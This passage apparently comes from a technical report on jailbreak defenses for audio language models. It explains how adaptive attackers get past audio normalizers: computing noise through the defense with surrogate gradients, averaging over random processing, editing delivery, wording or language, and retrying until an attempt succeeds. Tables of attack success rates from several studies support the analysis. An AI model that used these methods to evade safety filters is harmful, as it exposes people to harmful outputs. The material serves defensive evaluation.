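Some of the delay comes from waiting for more speech to arrive. A noise suppressor often uses sound from just after the moment it is cleaning, which is called look-ahead. If it works on 20-millisecond windows and waits for two more steps of 10 milliseconds each, it delays the audio by about 40 milliseconds, however fast the processor is. A codec such as EnCodec has to collect at least one frame, or 13 milliseconds of sound. These delays are short enough for live conversation.

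Diffusion purification can take longer, because the network usually processes a stretch of audio as a whole. Faster hardware shortens AudioPure's three cleaning steps, but not the wait to collect the audio. If a live version worked on one-second pieces, cleaning could not begin until a second after each piece started.

Transcription involves a similar wait, because later words help a recognizer identify earlier ones. The Realtime API has a setting for how long one of its transcription models waits before outputting text, with five levels from "minimal" to "xhigh". According to OpenAI's documentation, longer waits can improve accuracy.

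Estimating a speaker's usual pace, pitch or loudness takes even more speech. The normalizer needs 20 syllables to keep one miscounted syllable from changing its pace estimate by more than 5 percent, which takes 3.3 seconds at six syllables per second. It can estimate a low voice's pitch at a single moment from about 25 milliseconds of speech, but it probably needs at least a second for a stable median. The standard loudness meter needs 400 milliseconds for its first reading.

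A live normalizer that doesn't have these estimates yet can hold the speech back, pass it on uncorrected, or reuse estimates from earlier in the conversation. Holding the speech back delays the assistant's reply. Passing it on leaves the opening words unnormalized, and many short requests would be over before the estimates settled. Old estimates fail when a calm speaker starts to shout or someone else takes the phone.

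A turn-based system avoids most of this problem because it already waits for the person to finish speaking, so the normalizer can measure the whole request at once.

### Fast speech on a fixed clock

Correcting the speaking rate causes another problem because it changes how long the speech lasts. Slowing Qian and Li's fast readings from 235 to 150 words per minute takes a stretch factor α of 1.57, so four seconds of speech become 6.3 seconds. A turn-based model can receive the stretched recording as a file and process the extra 2.3 seconds of audio without waiting for it to play, so the added delay may be small.

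A model that listens on a fixed clock takes in one second of audio per second. OpenAI's *Connect a server to GPT-Live* tells developers to supply a continuous microphone stream at the pace of its recorded sample rate. After four seconds, the fast talker has said nearly 16 words, but a model receiving the slowed speech has only received ten. The backlog keeps growing:

backlog after t seconds of speech = (α − 1) · t = 0.57 · t

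The delay reaches 2.3 seconds after four seconds of speech and 17 seconds after half a minute. If the person says "stop" at the end of those four seconds, the model receives the word more than two seconds late, and the assistant keeps talking until then.

The normalizer could catch up by cutting out pauses, but with α at 1.57, silence would have to fill at least 36 percent of the time, and the software would have to delete all of it. It could also speed the speech up again, but that would defeat the purpose. Uberti and Malkani explain that WebRTC, the technology that carries GPT-Live's audio, can already do this on a small scale, subtly stretching sound when data arrives late and then briefly speeding up playback to return to real time. This works because the delays are brief, whereas a fast talker may stay fast for the whole conversation.

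Slow speech causes the opposite problem. To bring Qian and Li's whispered readings from 120 words per minute up to 150, the normalizer has to fit each four seconds of speech into 3.2. A live system would keep running out of audio, because it can't send words the person hasn't said yet. It would have to wait at the start or leave gaps between words.

Changes to pace can also cause errors in the software that detects when someone has finished speaking. By default, the Realtime API treats 500 milliseconds of silence as the end of a turn. If the normalizer stretches pauses along with the words, a 350-millisecond pause between two clauses becomes 548 milliseconds, and the assistant may interrupt. The API also offers a more advanced detector that waits longer when speech trails off in an "uhhm". Re-synthesis from a transcript could remove that cue, because speech recognizers often leave out such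 sounds.

For a model that processes speech continuously, it therefore makes sense to correct only properties that can be changed without altering the duration, such as loudness and pitch. A separate safety check can still receive slowed speech as short files, because it doesn't have to keep pace with the conversation.

### Noise reduction in commercial voice services

Commercial services already offer noise filtering, which a normalizer might use. OpenAI's Realtime API has a filter with one setting for close microphones, such as headphones, and another for distant ones, such as those in laptops or conference rooms. A number from 0 to 1 controls its strength. The filter is off by default, according to OpenAI's reference pages.

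The filter processes the audio before both the turn detector and the model. OpenAI says it is meant to reduce false detections of speech and help the model perceive the input better. The setting's documentation doesn't mention safety. The tests in which noise reduction increased transcription errors don't necessarily contradict the claim about perception, because they used different filters and OpenAI could have trained its models on filtered audio.

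Microsoft's Voice Live service for developers has similar settings for "deep noise suppression" and echo cancellation, which removes the assistant's own voice when the microphone picks it up. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) presents better handling of background noise as a strength of the model itself.

A developer who also wants to standardize pace, pitch or emotion has to do so before the audio reaches the service. The Realtime API makes this fairly practical for turn-based conversation. Developers can switch off its automatic turn detection and trigger each answer themselves, so they can collect a complete request, normalize it and then send it. They can also retrieve the audio after noise reduction to check whether it damaged any words.

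## Can an attacker who knows about the normalizer get past it?

In most published tests on optimized noise, the attacker didn't know about the defense. These tests measure whether an attack built without the defense in mind still works against it. They are useful for assessing attacks already in circulation, but a poor guide to what happens once attackers learn of the defense and compute noise for the model and the normalizer together. Developers can't rely on secrecy to prevent this. OpenAI's public documentation describes its noise filter, and anyone can guess that a voice service resamples or compresses its audio.

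An adaptive attacker knows the defense and designs the attack to get past it. Hussain and colleagues argue that testing only against attackers who don't do this gives a false sense of security. They follow guidelines from image research under which evaluators assume an "infinitely thorough" opponent. A successful adaptive attack shows that the defense can be broken, but a failed one doesn't prove the defense is secure, because that particular attack may have been too weak.

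### Computing noise through the defense

Let M be the model, N the normalizer, x the speech and δ the attacker's noise. An attacker who doesn't know about the normalizer looks for a small δ that makes M(x + δ) a harmful answer. An adaptive attacker does the same for

M(N(x + δ))

A smoothing filter makes the attack barely harder. The filter's output changes gradually with its input, so the attacker can still calculate the gradient, which gives the direction, up or down, to change each audio sample to make the harmful answer more likely.

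Rounding is more difficult for the attacker. If a normalizer rounds every sample to the nearest hundred, raising a sample from 120 to 121 changes nothing, while raising it from 149 to 151 makes the output jump from 100 to 200. The calculated effect of a small change is zero almost everywhere, so it doesn't show the attacker which way to adjust the audio. A neural codec causes the same problem when it replaces a vector with the nearest entry in its codebook.

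Evaluators get around this with a smooth stand-in for the normalizer. They run the audio through the real normalizer to see how the model responds, but calculate the direction in which to adjust the audio as if the stand-in had processed it. The simplest stand-in assumes the normalizer left the audio unchanged, which works well for light processing but badly for heavy processing. The attack gets stronger as the stand-in imitates the normalizer more closely.

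Random processing, such as noise flooding, gives a different result each time, so a direction calculated from one run may be wrong for the next. Evaluators therefore average over many runs and look for attack noise that works on most of them, which takes more computation.

Attackers without access to the model's internals can estimate which direction to change the audio by sending many slightly different recordings and comparing the answers, or they can compute the noise on one model and try it on another. Peri and colleagues reused noise across models and across recordings, and it succeeded about 10 percent of the time on average, compared with 90 percent for noise computed against the target itself. They also note that providers may limit how many requests a user can send, which would make estimation impractical.

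### Simple filters against speech recognizers

*Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018) reported an early adaptive test on audio. Simple processing looked promising at first, cutting the success rate of an attack on a classifier of one-word commands from 84 percent to between 2 and 3 percent.

They then let the attacker plan for the processing. The attacker had to add noise that made DeepSpeech transcribe a phrase of the attacker's choice. They used 50 recordings from each of two speech collections, LibriSpeech and Mozilla's Common Voice. The last column gives the peak of the noise as a share of the peak of the speech, converted from the paper's decibel figures for LibriSpeech.

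| Processing | Attack success, LibriSpeech | Attack success, Common Voice | Peak of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.6% |
| Downsampling and restoring | 92% | 90% | 8.5% |
| Median smoothing | 98% | 96% | 6.6% |
| Quantization (rounding) | 98% | 100% | 28% |

All three defenses failed, but the attacker had to use louder noise. With quantization, Yang and colleagues measured about an eighteenfold rise in the peak of the noise, to more than a quarter of the peak of the speech. This contradicts their claim that the increase was small and that people wouldn't notice it.

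The same paper proposed a detector that transcribes the first part of a recording separately and checks whether the result matches the start of the full transcript. Yang and colleagues attacked it in several ways and concluded that it was resistant. One of their attacks succeeded only 2 percent of the time. Hussain and colleagues cite later work that fooled the detector every time with an attack that accounted for the different places the detector might cut the recording.

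### Is re-synthesis harder to evade?

WaveGuard, the detector by Hussain and colleagues, compares transcripts of the audio before and after processing. To evade it, an attacker needs noise that makes DeepSpeech produce the same chosen phrase both times.

The table shows how well the detector separated attacked recordings from ordinary ones. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column shows how far the peak of the adaptive attacker's noise was below the peak of the speech. Without a defense, noise 45 decibels below the speech was enough for the attack.

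| Processing | Score, unaware attacker | Score, adaptive attacker | Noise below speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 1.00 | 0.45 | 44 dB |
| Quantization | 0.99 | 0.11 | 37 dB |
| Downsampling and restoring | 1.00 | 0.31 | 33 dB |
| Rebuilding from a mel-spectrogram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 29 dB |
| Rebuilding from linear-prediction weights | 1.00 | 0.94 | 29 dB |
| Mel-spectrogram, much louder noise allowed | – | 0.48 | 15 dB |
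| Linear prediction, much louder noise allowed | – | 0.21 | 17 dB |

Scores below 0.5 mean that attacked recordings looked less suspicious than ordinary ones. The attacker had optimized the two transcripts to match, while processing sometimes changes a word or two of an ordinary recording.

The two re-synthesis methods held up much better because they keep little except the features that distinguish one speech sound from another. Noise has to alter those features to survive re-synthesis, and people can hear such a change. Hussain and colleagues compare a 31-decibel gap to the difference between a person talking and the background of a quiet room, so noise only 15 decibels below the speech is plainly audible.

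Audible noise can reveal an attack hidden in a song or played near someone else's phone. It helps much less against a jailbreak, because the attacker is usually the user and can send a clip that sounds terrible without anyone else having to listen to it. A service could reject very noisy audio, but that would also turn away people calling from a busy street.

The attack in WaveGuard's adaptive test was also harder than a jailbreak. The noise had to work both before and after processing. A normalizer in front of a model discards the original audio, so the attacker's noise only has to work after processing. Hussain and colleagues also argue that speech recognizers are difficult targets because every part of the transcript has to come out right. Peri and colleagues designed their jailbreak noise to make the model begin with a phrase of agreement, after which it tends to continue by itself. That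 is probably an easier goal, although no one appears to have run WaveGuard's adaptive test on an audio language model.

Linear-prediction re-synthesis uses random noise to generate the new voice. In their test, Hussain and colleagues fixed the random numbers so that the attacker knew them in advance, which gave the attacker an advantage. A deployed system could draw new numbers for each recording.

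### Which attacker, and how much access?

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), a different group from the one that studied the frequencies of jailbreak noise, ran a larger study on software that identifies speakers by their voices. In *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, they tried 22 kinds of processing against seven attacks, then adapted the attacks to the defenses. Most of the defenses stopped working, and which ones still worked depended on the attacker's access to the system.

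MP3 and AAC compression can use a constant bitrate or a variable one, which uses more data for the passages that need it. Attackers with full access, using the stand-in that assumes compression leaves the audio unchanged, easily broke the variable-bitrate versions. Under one attack, accuracy was 70 percentage points lower with AAC and 60 points lower with MP3 than when the attacker didn't know about the compression. Most of the same attacks made no progress against the constant-bitrate versions, and the one that did needed noise 18 to 20 decibels louder.

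Chen and colleagues investigated why and found that variable-bitrate compression changes the audio less, so the stand-in imitates it well. They expect that breaking the constant-bitrate versions would take a better stand-in, which they leave to future work. Those versions may therefore have withstood the attack only because it was crude.

The ranking reversed against attackers who could only send recordings and read the results. The variable versions held up better because the shifting bitrate made these attackers' estimates of how to change a recording unreliable. Random processing also mostly withstood them, but it failed against attackers with full access, who could average over many runs.

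Most people who attack a commercial voice service have only the limited kind of access. But if the service runs an open model, attackers can download the same model, put a copy of the normalizer in front of it, and compute noise on their own computers before sending it. Anyone who only wants harmful answers from an open model can run it without the normalizer, so they don't need an adaptive attack.

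Chen and colleagues also combined processing with adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacked recordings. Under one strong adaptive attack, a model with this training alone was 54 percent accurate. Adding downsampling lowered accuracy to 44 percent. Accuracy rose to 86 percent when the researchers instead added a new method that randomly groups similar moments of speech and averages each group. When they tuned the attack further, the new method's advantage over training alone fell from 32 points to about 14. The new method also made attacks require about a hundred times more computation. A developer who can only process the audio can't use this approach, because it requires retraining the model.

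### Adaptive tests on audio language models

There is little evidence on audio language models themselves. In a limited-budget test, Peri and colleagues found that an attacker who knows about noise flooding can still succeed, though less often than against an undefended model and with noise that is easier to hear. This fits the pattern in speech recognition, where defenses often make attacks harder without preventing them.

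Jin and colleagues ran a broader comparison on LLaMA-Omni with AdvWave, the attack that adds a burst of noise after the request. They recomputed the burst with each defense in place. The table compares the resulting attack success rates with those from their main tests, in which the attacker ignored the defense.

| Defense | Unaware attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 78.1% |
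| Downsampling | 54.2% | 79.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 54.8% | 78.3% |
| Local smoothing | 56.5% | 80.6% |
| Reminder to be responsible | 46.2% | 72.9% |
| Written refusal examples | 21.7% | 73.3% |
| ALMGuard | 2.9% | 66.2% |

The three audio defenses stopped working entirely, and attacks succeeded slightly more often than with no defense. Jin and colleagues suggest that computing the noise through a filter makes it more robust, much as varied training data does for a model. But the largest increase is 2.5 percentage points, or 13 requests if they used the full set of 520, so chance could also explain it.

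ALMGuard lowered the attack success rate by 75 percentage points when the attacker ignored it, but by only 12 when the attacker planned for it. In the second case, two-thirds of the requests still drew harmful answers. The paper presents this as a success for ALMGuard, which did perform better than the other defenses.

The test covers one attack on one model, LLaMA-Omni, which audio processing had protected least. An adaptive test on Qwen2-Audio would have been more informative. Gaussian noise had stopped nearly all of AdvWave's attacks on that model, so an adaptive attack could have undone much more protection.

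### When the knowing attacker looks weaker

Prescott and colleagues show how an adaptive test can mislead. They put three neural codecs (EnCodec, DAC and Mimi) in front of speech recognizers and used three attacks to compute noise meant to cause as many transcription errors as possible. The first attack ignored the codec. The second, the usual adaptive method, used the stand-in that treats the codec as changing nothing. The third imitated the codec's rounding more closely. The codec picks the nearest codebook entry, while the imitation blends nearby entries according to their distance, so small changes in the audio have a gradual effect.

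The codecs looked highly effective against the usual adaptive attack method. With noise limited to 0.5 percent of full scale, Whisper's word error rate on attacked speech was about 7 percent with each of the three codecs and 77 percent without a codec. Its error rate on clean speech was 5 percent.

Those figures are too good to trust. The attack that ignored the codecs had produced error rates of 9 to 11 percent with noise only a fifth as strong. An attacker who knows about a defense can always fall back on the attack that ignores it, so extra knowledge should never make the attacker weaker. If it appears to in a test, the adaptive attack probably isn't working. Prescott and colleagues confirmed this by tracking the quantity the attack was supposed to increase, which had hardly changed.

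The closer imitation caused substantially more errors when the codec used few or a moderate number of codebooks, including the moderate settings that had worked best against the attack that ignored the codec. The tests used one fixed version of the attack and didn't tune it for each codec, so the results don't show the worst case. The attacks were also meant to garble transcripts, not to make a model comply with a harmful request.

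There is similar doubt about other forms of compression. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack on audio language models that survives lossy compression, so compression is an unreliable defense.

### Edited speech needs no gradients

An attacker who edits speech doesn't have to compute anything. They send a faster or angrier version of the request, read the answer and try another version if it fails. Every attempt passes through the normalizer, so any edit that succeeds has got past it, even if the attacker doesn't know it exists.

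An ideal normalizer shrinks the attacker's search by turning every edited version of a request into the same recording. How many different recordings the normalizer produces therefore matters more than how many edits the attacker tries.

An attacker can still use any feature that the normalizer doesn't standardize. Even if the normalizer reads a transcript aloud in a synthetic voice, the attacker can change the wording, for example by inventing a story, or switch to another language, such as Korean. These changes are often more effective than the ones the normalizer removes, such as screaming. In the ten-model evaluation by Feng and colleagues, for instance, 20 versions that varied delivery and language succeeded about twice as often as 20 ordinary audio edits.

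An attacker can also exploit the normalizer's mistakes. If the pitch tracker is off by an octave on hoarse speech, or the recognizer gets a shouted word wrong, some edited recordings will differ from the standard one after normalization. Patient attackers will find a few of these by trial and error, without understanding why they work.

### The arithmetic of repeated sampling

Suppose each edited version of a request has the same chance p of getting a harmful answer, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

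1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Now suppose a normalizer cuts p from 3 percent to 1 percent.

| Chance per attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 46% | 95% | 99 |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 299 |

The defense prevents more than half of the successes when an attacker gives up after 20 attempts, but only a third when the attacker makes 100. A more persistent attacker can cancel the benefit by making three times as many attempts. How much that matters depends on how hard it is to keep trying. A script can send 300 recordings to an unmonitored system overnight, but a service that suspends accounts after a dozen refusals would stop most people long before that.

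The formula exaggerates the danger when attempts aren't independent. In Qian and Li's tests on Qwen2-Audio, the six deliveries succeeded 29.1 percent of the time on average. If they had been independent, an attacker who tried all six would have succeeded on

1 − (1 − 0.291)⁶ = 87 percent

of the requests. The actual figure was 46 percent, because the deliveries mostly succeeded on the same requests.

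A normalizer that merges edits weakens independence much further, which helps the defender. If it turns n edits into only k different recordings, and the model always gives the same answer to the same recording, then k replaces n in the formula. With p at 3 percent, an attacker whose hundred edits become four recordings has an 11 percent chance of at least one success. If all the edits become the same recording, the chance stays at 3 percent however many the attacker tries.

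A normalizer that cuts p to 1 percent but leaves the recordings slightly different from one another gives an attacker with 100 attempts a 63 percent chance of success. One that leaves p at 3 percent but makes all the recordings identical gives the same attacker a 3 percent chance. A study that reported only the average success rate per edit would wrongly rank the first normalizer higher, so evaluators should also report how often at least one of many attempts succeeds.

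The calculation assumes that the model gives the same answer each time. Many services pick words partly at random, so the same recording may get a refusal once and a harmful answer later. Merging the edits then no longer limits the attacker to one chance, because sending the identical recording again is a new attempt. However, the service can now detect the attack by counting repeats, since a hundred different edits look like the same request sent a hundred times after normalization.

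Randomness inside the normalizer may also help an attacker who is just hoping for a lucky attempt. Noise flooding, for example, gives the model a new recording every time, even if the attacker sends the same file. In the speaker-recognition tests, randomness did hinder attackers who were using the system's answers to estimate which way to change their audio. A developer who is mainly worried about repeated attempts should prefer a normalizer that always produces the same output from the same words, such as one that transcribes the speech and reads the transcript in a fixed synthetic voice. Even then, the model will receive different recordings of the same words if the recognizer transcribes a scream differently from a whisper.
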